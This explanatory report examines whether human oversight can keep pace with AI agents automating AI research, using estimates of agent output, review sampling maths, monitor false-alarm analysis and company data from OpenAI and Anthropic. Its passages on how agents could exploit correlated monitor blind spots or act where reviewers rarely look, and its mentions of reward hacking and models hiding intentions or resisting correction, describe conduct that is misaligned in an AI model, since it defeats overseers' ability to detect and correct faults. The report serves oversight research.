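# Automated AI research by fast agents, and whether human understanding of AI can keep pace

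## What automating AI research means, and what people would need to understand

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of developing AI systems, from writing code to choosing experiments. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already hand much of this work to AI agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps by themselves, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. According to the British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Researchers disagree about how long people can keep understanding what the agents do and how the models that agents help to build will behave.

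The furthest stage of automating AI research is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, generation after generation. Wen (2026) points out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimisation is recursive self-improvement only if each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one. Wen's survey found systems that had done this in limited settings, but none whose self-improvement reliably accelerated. Whether human understanding can keep pace becomes a question well before that point, as soon as agents do a large share of the work and people are left to check it.

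### How a language model becomes a fast, parallel agent

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Given some text, it computes which tokens are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. On its own it can only produce text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program that acts on what it writes. When the model writes a command, for instance to run a test, the program executes it and adds the output to the text. The model reads the output and writes its next command, and the loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or cost. Many models also write out their working before each step. Observers can read this text, called the chain of thought, as well as the commands.

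Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff gave AI more and more of their coding work. From 2023 they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into a text editor. Later they used coding agents that could edit entire files. Today's agents also run the code and pass hours of work to other agents. Each step removed a point where a person could hardly avoid at least seeing the work, as they did when they pasted in the code themselves.

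Agents are easy to copy because a trained model is a file of numbers. A company can load the same file onto as many chips as it can afford, and every copy starts with all the original's skills, whereas a new human colleague would need months to learn the job. Copies can work on separate tasks or divide one task, and an agent can start other agents to help it. A user's post from October 2025, preserved in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), shows OpenAI's coding agent Codex managing 16 experimental runs at once.

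AI agents are also fast. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that one agent produces about 1,000 tokens, or two to three book pages, a second while reasoning. The estimate is based on a speed that the chip maker Nvidia reported for its own hardware running one particular model, so it better reflects what good equipment allows than an average over a working day. An agent still has to wait a week for a training run that needs a week of computing, though Lermen expects companies to give the idle capacity to other agents in the meantime.

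### The work that agents are taking over

When the research group Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers in 2024, they described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Hypotheses came quickly, and implementing them took up the time. Two years later Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) drew a finer map, modelled on O*NET, the catalogue that economists use to break American occupations down into tasks. It lists more than sixty tasks in six phases, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same phases to sort what the company's agents write:

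1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. A team might have to choose whether a training recipe that worked on a small model deserves a large and expensive run.
2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications, for example a comparison between two training procedures that differ in a single respect.
3. Build code and datasets, such as the code that carries out that comparison.
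4. Run training and tests, and keep the hardware and the public services going. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and the company's model Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours.
5. Analyze experiments and models, for example by working out why a new model scored poorly on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models.
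6. Communicate findings and decisions, as in a memo that sums up what a series of experiments showed.

Agents have not taken on all six tasks at the same pace, and high-level planning was still a very small part of their output at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI uses its own judgement to rate each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 2, a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 4, an agent completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. At 5, there is little or no human involvement. As a task's rating rises, people see less of the work in the ordinary course of their jobs, so they have to make a separate effort to learn about it.

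Epoch AI notes that AI systems may not need to write the memo in the last phase if they have other ways of passing results to each other. A laboratory that ran on agents could then drop the memo without slowing down, but its staff would lose one of their main sources of knowledge about what was going on. Epoch AI also allows that future systems might make progress in ways quite unlike present human research, in which case a list of today's tasks would miss the most important activity.

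### From Good's machine to the "research intern"

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), an essay sceptical of the companies' claims, traces the idea to 1965 and to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added, in a passage quoted in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper), that this would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So even in Good's version, people depend on the machine to explain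 what they need to know.

OpenAI based a plan for alignment research on something close to that proviso. An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its developers and users intend, by acceptable means. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, proposed building AI systems that would do this research faster and better than people could. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing the work instead of producing it. The plan explicitly relied on the belief that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI help. It also listed ways it might fail. An AI assistant's subtle biases could grow when people relied on it to evaluate other systems, and the least capable model useful for alignment research might already be too dangerous.

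A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to carry out the plan. The team aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI set a deadline of four years and pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Its reason was that existing alignment methods relied on people to supervise AI, and people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team planned to use AI systems to help judge other AI systems, an approach known as scalable oversight. It also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to test whether its detection methods caught them. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised share of computing power.

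In October 2025 OpenAI set two goals for automating AI research as a whole. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company aimed to build a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, The Decoder reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips and that "we may totally fail at this goal." In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. By "research intern" it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 goal stands, and OpenAI says the automated researcher should work under human supervision. It also says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement.

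OpenAI still hopes that an automated AI researcher can also serve as an automated alignment researcher. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear automation will speed up other AI capabilities while alignment falls behind.

### Four things an overseer might do

Oversight means detecting unwanted behaviour or properties of an AI system by auditing it beforehand, monitoring it in use or investigating afterwards. When people ask whether human overseers can "keep up" with agents, they may mean any of four different achievements, and an invented case helps to tell them apart. Suppose a company asks an agent to make a model better at programming. Overnight, the agent tries thirty changes to the training procedure. In the morning it recommends one of them, a rule that gives the model partial credit during training for programs that pass some of their checks. The model trained under this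 rule solves 70 of the 100 problems on a test, while its predecessor solved 62.

An overseer might start by following what the agent did: which files it changed, which runs it launched, and what it gave up on and why. The overseer would then know about the 29 other attempts, which matters because the best of thirty results will tend to look good partly by luck. But a complete record of the agent's actions is not enough to tell whether the improvement is real.

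To settle that, the overseer has to verify the result, which could mean repeating the training several times from different random starting points, testing the model on new problems, and checking that the training data contained no test answers. The overseer can do this without reading the agent's notes, and a computer can do most of the work. If the score holds up, the overseer knows that the new rule raises it but may not know why.

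The company will want to predict how the model behaves on work unlike any of the test problems. For example, if a program's built-in checks are faulty, the model might report the fault or write code that satisfies the faulty checks. An overseer can sometimes predict which it will do by trying the model on many similar cases and assuming that the pattern will continue. That assumption is weakest in new kinds of situations, which are often the ones that matter.

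To explain the model's behaviour, people would need to identify what it learned from partial credit that raised its score. It may have learned to break a hard problem into pieces, or to recognise which checks are easy to pass without solving the problem. The second would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the score's designers did not intend. Both explanations fit the 70 correct answers, but they lead to opposite expectations about how the model would behave in a customer's code and opposite decisions about whether to keep the rule.

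Understanding here means being able to explain why a system acts as it does and to predict what it will do in new situations. People can verify that something works without understanding it in this sense. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. AI developers are used to this too, since training, not a person, sets the billions of numbers inside a model, and human researchers often adopt a change because it works.

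Even so, a person who spends a week on a change to the training procedure knows what they expected, what surprised them and which results they distrust, and colleagues can ask them about it. When an agent does the same work overnight, nobody gains that knowledge unless they deliberately try to. Anthropic quotes an employee who illustrates the worry, though it is only one remark from an internal discussion. The employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

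### The argument that understanding will fall behind

Lermen makes the most direct case that automated research will outrun human understanding, with consequences that people may be unable to undo. The argument has four premises.

1. Agents will produce more than people can read. Thousands of copies, working around the clock, will write code, notes and results far faster than any human staff could go through them.
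2. New generations of models will arrive faster than people can study them. Better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, so the time in which to examine one system, draw lessons and apply them to its successor will shrink.
3. Summaries and AI monitors will not reliably fill the gap. People tend to stop double-checking an automated process that seems to work. A model's chain of thought may not reflect its actual reasoning, and future models may not reason in words at all. An AI monitor, moreover, is only as good as its own alignment, and reliable alignment is what the research has yet to achieve.
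4. People who lack understanding cannot correct a system that goes wrong. They may not notice the fault in time. And a system much more capable than they are might misrepresent its intentions and resist being changed, so that the usual remedies of going back to an earlier model, retraining or pausing would no longer be open to them.

The argument needs all four. A large volume of output does little harm if short summaries convey what matters in it, which is roughly what OpenAI was relying on in 2022 when it said that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Having little time for study matters less if AI systems can do the studying and people can trust their reports. And if developers can always return to an earlier model, they can tolerate large gaps in their understanding of the current one.

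The premises also affect some of an overseer's tasks more than others. Volume makes the agents hard to follow, and rapid succession leaves people less time to build up the ability to predict and explain. Verification is affected least, because machines can do so much of it. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far people can steer a system when they have verified its results but don't understand how it works.

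## Two calculations: how much people can read, and how long they would have to study each system

Lermen uses simple arithmetic to support the first two premises of this argument, on reading and on study time. Both results depend heavily on the inputs.

### Ten thousand agents and a thousand readers

A laboratory with 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens a second, would produce 864 billion tokens a day. Lermen compares this with 1,000 people who do nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. Each would read 600,000 words a week, and together they would read 600 million, or about 86 million a day averaged over the week.

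Agents write about 10,000 times as much each day as their human overseers can read. This number is called the compression ratio, because a summary of all the work would have to be about 10,000 times shorter than the original for the overseers to keep up. A 300-page book shortened that much would be about nine words long.

A single agent running at this speed writes about 600 million tokens a week, which is as much as the thousand readers can read. Running fewer agents would therefore not solve the laboratory's problem, since even 100 agents would write 100 times as much as the readers can read.

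Lermen then projects the ratio from September 2026 to September 2030. He assumes that each agent's speed stays the same and that the number of agents grows in proportion to the world's AI computing power, doubling every seven months. The number would double almost seven times in four years, multiplying the ratio by nearly 120, to about 1.2 million. The thousand readers could then read less than a millionth of what the agents wrote.

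The seven-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which fitted a trend to the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter since 2022. It found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Over four years, that range gives a ratio between about 540,000 and 2.8 million.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the amount of computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a trend line that starts in 2022 includes that surge. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

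A month later, Li published a measure closer to what Lermen needs. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how much agent work the world's chips could do, rather than how much raw arithmetic. That capacity grew 4.6 times over the year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. New chips can improve much more at running agents than they do in arithmetic speed.

| Growth per year | What it measures | Growth over four years | Compression ratio in September 2030 |
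|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 39× | 390,000 |
| 3.3× | Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2022 (Lermen's choice) | 119× | 1.2 million |
| 4.6× | Capacity to run agents, over one year | 448× | 4.5 million |

The last row is the least reliable forecast because it extrapolates one year's growth over four years. But even in the first row, the thousand readers would read only one word in 390,000.

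World totals are also only a rough guide to any one company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in a year, and both OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the industry in 2025. The record for the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Lermen's figure may therefore fit a leading company better than the world as a whole. A company can also give agents a larger share of the chips it already has. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. No company can buy chips that fast, so this growth must slow once agents use most of the available chips.

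### How far off the inputs could be

The assumed speed of 1,000 tokens a second is probably too high. It comes from an Nvidia demonstration that measured how fast the hardware could serve a single user. Companies usually run many agents on the same chips, which produces more text in total but slows each agent down. If an agent averages 100 tokens a second over a whole day, including time spent waiting, the ratio falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

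The number of agents, on the other hand, may be far too low. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI chips could be made with the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, since this memory is the component that limits chip production. It then multiplies the number of chips by the number of agents each can run at once. The result is tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper one. Running day and night, the agents using the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Since a week has 168 hours and a working week 40, the lower figure corresponds to about 33 million agents. A company that devoted a thousandth of that number to AI research would have 33,000, three times as many as Lermen assumes.

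In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a company like OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", meaning AI systems that match a person's output on the tasks AI can do. The estimate's 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Several smaller inputs matter too. Lermen counts a token as a whole word instead of three quarters of one, and correcting this lowers the 10,000 figure to roughly 7,600. More realistic assumptions about reading would raise it. People can read easy prose at 250 words a minute, but hardly unfamiliar code, nobody reads attentively for 40 hours a week, and few laboratories would employ a thousand people just to read. Reading at 100 words a minute for 20 hours a week would alone make the ratio five times as high.

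Agents also read far more than they write. Epoch AI modelled typical agent requests with 25,000 to 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, to estimate how many agents the world's chips can serve. Someone who wants to know why an agent made a decision may need to see that input. But most of it is likely to be text the agent already had at the previous step, so there is much less new material to read than those figures suggest.

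The figure of 10,000 could easily be off by a factor of ten or more in either direction. If every doubtful input is wrong in the direction that favours human readers, there are 1,000 agents, each producing 100 tokens a second at three quarters of a word per token. They would still write about 75 times as much as Lermen's thousand tireless readers can read, so people could read a little over 1% of the output. A laboratory that relies on agents at anything like this scale therefore cannot read everything they write.

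The calculation leaves out how much of the output anyone needs to read. Much of it will be abandoned attempts, repeated test results and intermediate work that no colleague would want to see. A laboratory could also ask its agents to write less.

### Managers never read everything either

The head of a laboratory with a thousand employees doesn't read all their code, let alone know what they thought while writing it. Managers instead check samples, look harder where more is at stake, and rely on the people below them to report problems. Each of these methods works differently when agents do the work.

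Random samples are the easiest to analyse. Say that reviewers read a random share f of all the changes agents make to a laboratory's code and data, and that they recognise a bad change whenever they read one. Any particular bad change then escapes with probability 1 − f. If there are k separate bad changes, all of them escape with probability

(1 − f)^k.

With a compression ratio of 10,000, f is 0.0001, so the reviewers have one chance in 10,000 of finding a lone bad change. Agents would have to make about 6,900 bad changes before the reviewers had an even chance of catching at least one, because 0.9999^6,900 is about 0.5. For a 95% chance, agents would have to make about 30,000. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad changes they read, both numbers double.

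How much this matters depends on the fault. Imagine that agents make 10 million changes in a month and that reviewers read 1,000 of them:

- If one change in 100 contains the same careless habit, reviewers will come across it about ten times, and they have almost no chance of missing it.
- If one in 10,000 contains a subtler fault, there are 1,000 bad changes, and reviewers have about a 10% chance of seeing any.
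- If there is only one bad change, they will miss it 9,999 times out of 10,000.

The compression ratio hardly matters for common faults. A thousand randomly chosen changes give as good an estimate of a 1% error rate whether agents made 10 million changes or 10 billion, just as a pollster needs no larger sample for a larger country. A company can therefore check whether its agents generally write decent code by reviewing a small sample. But sampling is likely to miss rare faults, and some of the worst faults could be rare. For example, one altered line in the code that monitors other agents might do more harm than 100,000 badly written functions.

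That is a reason to read selectively. If 1% of the changes affect sensitive systems, such as the training code, and reviewers spend all their time on those, they can read one in 100 of the sensitive changes. They would then have an even chance of catching a bad change if about 69 of the sensitive changes were bad. But the laboratory has to know in advance which changes are sensitive, and reviewers learn nothing about the other 99%. An agent trying to avoid notice could also act where people seldom look.

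The comparison with managers is weakest where managers rely on subordinates. Employees can answer for their own work, and a few will complain loudly when they see something wrong. If agents do the work and other AI systems summarise it, the manager no longer has those people to rely on. Lermen cites Google DeepMind's safety agenda as an example of such a system. It proposes that cheap AI monitors examine everything and pass uncertain cases to more capable ones, an approach that depends heavily on how accurate the monitors are.

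### What false alarms do to a good monitor

An automated monitor with a low error rate can still flag more changes than people can read. For example, 100 of the same 10 million changes might be bad. A monitor that reads all 10 million might flag 99% of the bad changes and mistakenly flag 1% of the good ones.

The monitor will flag 99 bad changes and about 100,000 good ones, so about one flagged change in a thousand is bad. Reviewers who can read 1,000 changes a month will get through 1% of the flagged changes and find, on average, one bad change. This is a large improvement, since without the monitor they would find an average of one every hundred months, but they still miss 99 of the 100 bad changes.

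A second monitor could help a great deal if it were just as accurate, examined only the flagged changes, and made its mistakes independently of the first. It would flag 98 of the bad changes and only about 1,000 good ones. The reviewers would then face roughly 1,100 alarms, of which about one in eleven would be genuine, and they could read nearly all of them. In a case like this, two stages of checking reduce 10 million changes to a number people can manage, which is close to the compression Lermen asks for.

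The whole gain depends on the two monitors making their errors independently. Two copies of the same model, or two models with similar training, will tend to misjudge the same cases. If the second monitor raised exactly the same false alarms as the first, it would remove none of them. Missing the same bad changes is worse, because a change that both monitors misread as harmless never reaches a person. An agent that knew how the monitors worked could look for such changes on purpose, and the 1% that slips through would then no longer be random.

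So the volume of output does not by itself defeat oversight, because monitors can take over the reading from people. People then need good evidence about how often the monitors fail and whether they fail together. Lermen adds that people who see many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

### How long a system stays current

Lermen's second calculation concerns time. He writes C for how capable an automated AI researcher is at AI research, and supposes that it improves at a rate proportional to C:

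dC/dt = kC.

The left side is the speed at which capability grows, and k is a constant. A researcher twice as capable makes twice as much progress in a month, and that progress makes the researcher more capable. Human researchers don't have this loop, since their discoveries don't make their brains faster. C therefore grows exponentially, doubling about every 0.69/k. If k were 0.1 per month, C would double roughly every seven months.

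The equation shows what follows if progress is proportional to capability, but it is not evidence that progress is proportional. Lermen acknowledges that the model depends on automated research getting past obstacles such as slow experiments, limited data and hardware supply. C also has no unit, so it is hard to say what doubling it would mean.

Another limitation of this equation is that people would have as long to study the tenth generation of AI systems as the first, because exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Study time would shrink only if k jumped when agents took over the research, or if growth were faster than exponential.

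To get a number for present progress, Lermen combines two measured trends. Computing power doubles every seven months, on the older Epoch AI figure. Better algorithms also halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to a 2024 study he cites. Multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms gives "effective compute": twice the chips and twice the efficiency make four times as much. When two quantities grow exponentially, the growth rates of their product add up:

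1/7 + 1/8 = 15/56, and 56/15 ≈ 3.7 months.

The efficiency trend is the less certain of the two. Its doubling time has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which gives a combined doubling time of 2.9 to 4.7 months. With the newer nine-month figure for chips and eight months for algorithms, the combined doubling time is 4.2 months.

Effective compute doubles every 3.7 months, so during a six-month study it doubles 1.6 times, which triples it. Researchers are already studying systems well behind the latest. These trends come mostly from years when people did the research.

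Their work is not necessarily out of date. Effective compute measures what goes into a model, and tripling it does not make a model three times as capable. Many findings about one model may well hold for its successor. A study loses its value when new systems behave in ways the old ones did not, and a doubling time does not show how often that happens.

### Whether the doublings speed up

Economists have a standard method for judging whether research will accelerate when its results speed up further research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) applies this method to AI software. In its model, research effort drives progress, but each advance can make the next one harder to find.

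The key quantity is the returns to research, often written r, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. If agents do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many agents, so research effort arrives twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency needs more effort than the last.

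With r = 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much effort as the one before. The effort arrives twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.41/2, or 71%, of the time. With r = 1, each doubling needs twice the effort, and the time stays the same. With r = ½, each one needs four times the effort and takes twice as long. As an equation this is

dC/dt = kC^(2 − 1/r),

and Lermen's model is the case r = 1.

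In this example, a team begins a new six-month study as soon as it finishes the last. To keep the arithmetic simple, the first doubling also takes six months. The table shows how many doublings occur during each study.

| Returns to research | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = ½ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| r = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r = 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

With low returns, the team catches up over time. In Lermen's case, it always stays one doubling behind. With high returns, it falls behind quickly. By the time the team reports on its third study, the newest system is nearly twelve times as efficient as the one it studied. Soon afterwards, in the 21st month, the last row's equation gives an infinite number of doublings. No real process does that, so some physical or practical limit must slow progress before then. Davidson and Houlden's model has three factors: how close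 software is to such limits, the returns to research, and how much automation speeds up research at the start.

Nobody has measured r for research done entirely by agents. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates it by comparing how fast AI software improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew. Forethought found that software had probably improved faster, which in its model means r is above 1. AI progress could then keep accelerating through better software alone, and the first systems that can fully automate AI development might produce much better ones within months.

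The computing power available for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, which weakens this evidence. If larger experiments produced part of the progress, comparing progress with the number of researchers gives them too much credit and overstates what more agents could do with the same chips.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress at the current rate into one year. If so, AI would progress at least as much during a six-month study as it now does in eighteen months, which is nearly five of Lermen's doublings instead of 1.6. The 60% is a judgement about an explosion that has already begun, and it depends on the model's assumptions about r and limits.

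### What could slow the loop

The philosopher Thorstad doubts that explosive growth will happen. Lermen cites Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) and lists four bottlenecks that could prevent it: the time experiments take, limited data, the supply of hardware, and ideas that become harder to find. The model already includes the last of these, as a low value of r. The other three limit how much useful research a growing number of agents can do.

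Experiments take time however quickly agents think. Suppose one round of research takes ten days, eight for planning and coding and two for a training run. If agents eliminated the eight days, each round would still take two, so research would go at most five times as fast. Agents could speed it up further by planning better experiments, using smaller ones or running several at once. But some questions about large models need large training runs, and a later experiment often depends on the result of an earlier one. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that such limits on parallel work could delay a singularity, even after automation has produced millions of virtual researchers. A singularity here means growth that, within the model, keeps accelerating without limit.

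Computing power is harder to reason about, because it runs both the agents and their experiments. Economists ask how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of agent labour, L, and one unit of computing power for experiments, K, and keeps K fixed.

If useful research follows the formula √(K × L), the laboratory needs four times as many agents to do twice as much of it. This cancels the acceleration in the r = 2 case above. Each doubling of software still needs 1.41 times as much effort as the last, but twice as many agents now supply only 1.41 times as much effort, so the doublings keep a steady pace.

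If the two inputs replace each other less easily, as in the formula 2/(1/K + 1/L), ten times as many agents raise research by 82%, and adding more agents can never more than double it. The doublings then eventually take longer, even when r = 2. If the inputs replace each other more easily than in the square-root formula, there is no such limit, and extra agents can largely make up for missing chips.

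One reply is that K does not stay fixed. More efficient software gets more out of the same chips, both in experiments and in running agents, so part of the bottleneck eases as research advances. This helps most with questions that researchers can answer using small models, and less with those that require experiments at the largest scale, because that scale keeps growing.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give a more general reply in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They extend the model from software to the whole economy and find two feedback loops that work against diminishing returns. First, advances in one field help others. For example, better software might help design better chips, which then run more software research. Second, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the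 diminishing returns, so a field whose own returns are too low to sustain an explosion might still take part in one.

In one simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this outcome if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, so the result depends heavily on that condition. Bottlenecks are temporary if agents soon take over the tasks that hold research back, but a sceptic can accept the whole model and still doubt that they will.

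Korinek, who co-wrote that paper, reaches a more cautious conclusion in a review with another economist, Trammell. They find that fully automating production would by itself raise economic growth dramatically, while automating research and development would speed up the transformation but might not bring it about alone. Both works are about economic growth, which could lag years behind a burst of progress inside an AI company. If a singularity takes six years, AI systems could therefore start changing too fast to study long before then, or people could have several years in which to study them.

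Bottlenecks would give people more time but not much less to read. While agents wait for scarce chips, they can write more plans, analyses of old results and code for experiments that may never run. Slow experiments would still help overseers, because large training runs would remain rare and expensive, and people could insist on understanding the last one before they approved the next. Lermen doubts that agents would speed up the study of these systems as much as they speed up other AI research, because he thinks progress in alignment is harder to score.

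## Measurements from inside AI companies

Lermen had to make assumptions about how many agents a laboratory runs and how fast AI improves. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures on both, and an outside group spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. There is now a good deal of data on what agents do, but much less on what people still know about the agents' work.

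### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's first figures, published in September 2026, compare how long agents run with how long staff work. Before June, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. The figures include managers and people who build infrastructure among the researchers, and omit some of the tools that staff use.

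An agent-workday measures only time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean three extra researchers for every person, though *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) notes that it may sound that way.

AI use also varied widely among researchers. In August the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI put the median at $2,400 in its second report, on 18 November. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

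These numbers provide a rough check on the 10,000 agents in Lermen's calculation. Over a 40-hour week, 3.1 agent-workdays per workday comes to 124 hours of agent time for each researcher. A research organisation of 1,000 people would then keep the equivalent of about 740 agents running day and night, less than a tenth of Lermen's number. At 100 tokens a second, those agents would write about 56 times as much as the 1,000 people could read if they spent all 40 hours reading. If other work left them only four hours a week to read, the ratio would be about 560.

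So in August OpenAI was well short of Lermen's case, though its staff could already read only a small part of what their agents wrote. That gap may close soon. If agent hours grew as fast as the median researcher's spending, which roughly quadrupled between the two reports, the same 1,000 people would have had about 3,000 agents running by the autumn. Two more doublings would take them past 10,000. But spending is only a loose guide to hours, because an hour of a newer model can cost more or less than an hour of an older one.

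OpenAI also estimated how often its agents succeed. For the September report, it used an AI classifier to estimate from session records how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had completed it. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But someone had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

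According to the November report, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. These were tasks that researchers delegated (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026), so the percentage depends partly on what people choose to hand over. It also varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

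People still have plenty to do when an agent succeeds at 46% of tasks. If a day's project consists of three such tasks and failures are independent, the agent would complete all three alone about one time in ten. At a 79% success rate, it would do so about half the time.

The September success rates exclude every session whose outcome the classifier could not determine. That is reasonable for a measurement, but it removes the cases where nobody can easily tell whether the agent did well and where an overseer would most need to understand the work.

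As agents take over troubleshooting, researchers ask their colleagues for help less often. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers also posted less in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead.

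OpenAI presents this as easing a bottleneck, and it surely does. But the people who answered those questions also used to learn from them what was going wrong across the organisation. An Anthropic employee described a similar loss from asking Claude instead of colleagues, because small favours between colleagues used to create "a little debt, a little mutual awareness".

### Code and judgement at Anthropic

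Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, as of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

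Quantity matters for reviewers, though, because an engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need eight hours to give eight times as much code the same attention. Anthropic's engineers now direct and review more than they type, so they probably spend longer on review, but it is hard to see how they could spend eight times as long. Unless the new code is much easier to read, people must be giving each line less attention than before.

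Some of the work AI does may need less human review. Anthropic's staff use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and overdue cleanup. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The drop in errors is good evidence that the fixes worked, but a reviewer who spent fifteen minutes learning what each one changed would need 200 hours, or five working weeks.

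At Anthropic, a version of Claude now reviews every proposed change before it enters the codebase. In a retrospective test, Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs, so this is a real gain. The estimate doesn't include a false alarm rate or show how well the reviewer does on code that Claude wrote, where the writer and the reviewer may miss the same kinds of bugs.

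Anthropic considers code good if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. The only evidence on the second requirement is staff opinion. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all employees agreed.

Anthropic also measures how much Claude can do by itself. With each release, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code by an average of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview by about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Correctness checks define success in advance, so people can verify the result very well here without following how the model got there.

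To measure Claude's performance in everyday use, Anthropic has another copy of Claude judge whether each session succeeded without corrections from the user. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. The grader is again closely related to the model it grades, and users may leave mistakes uncorrected because they don't notice them.

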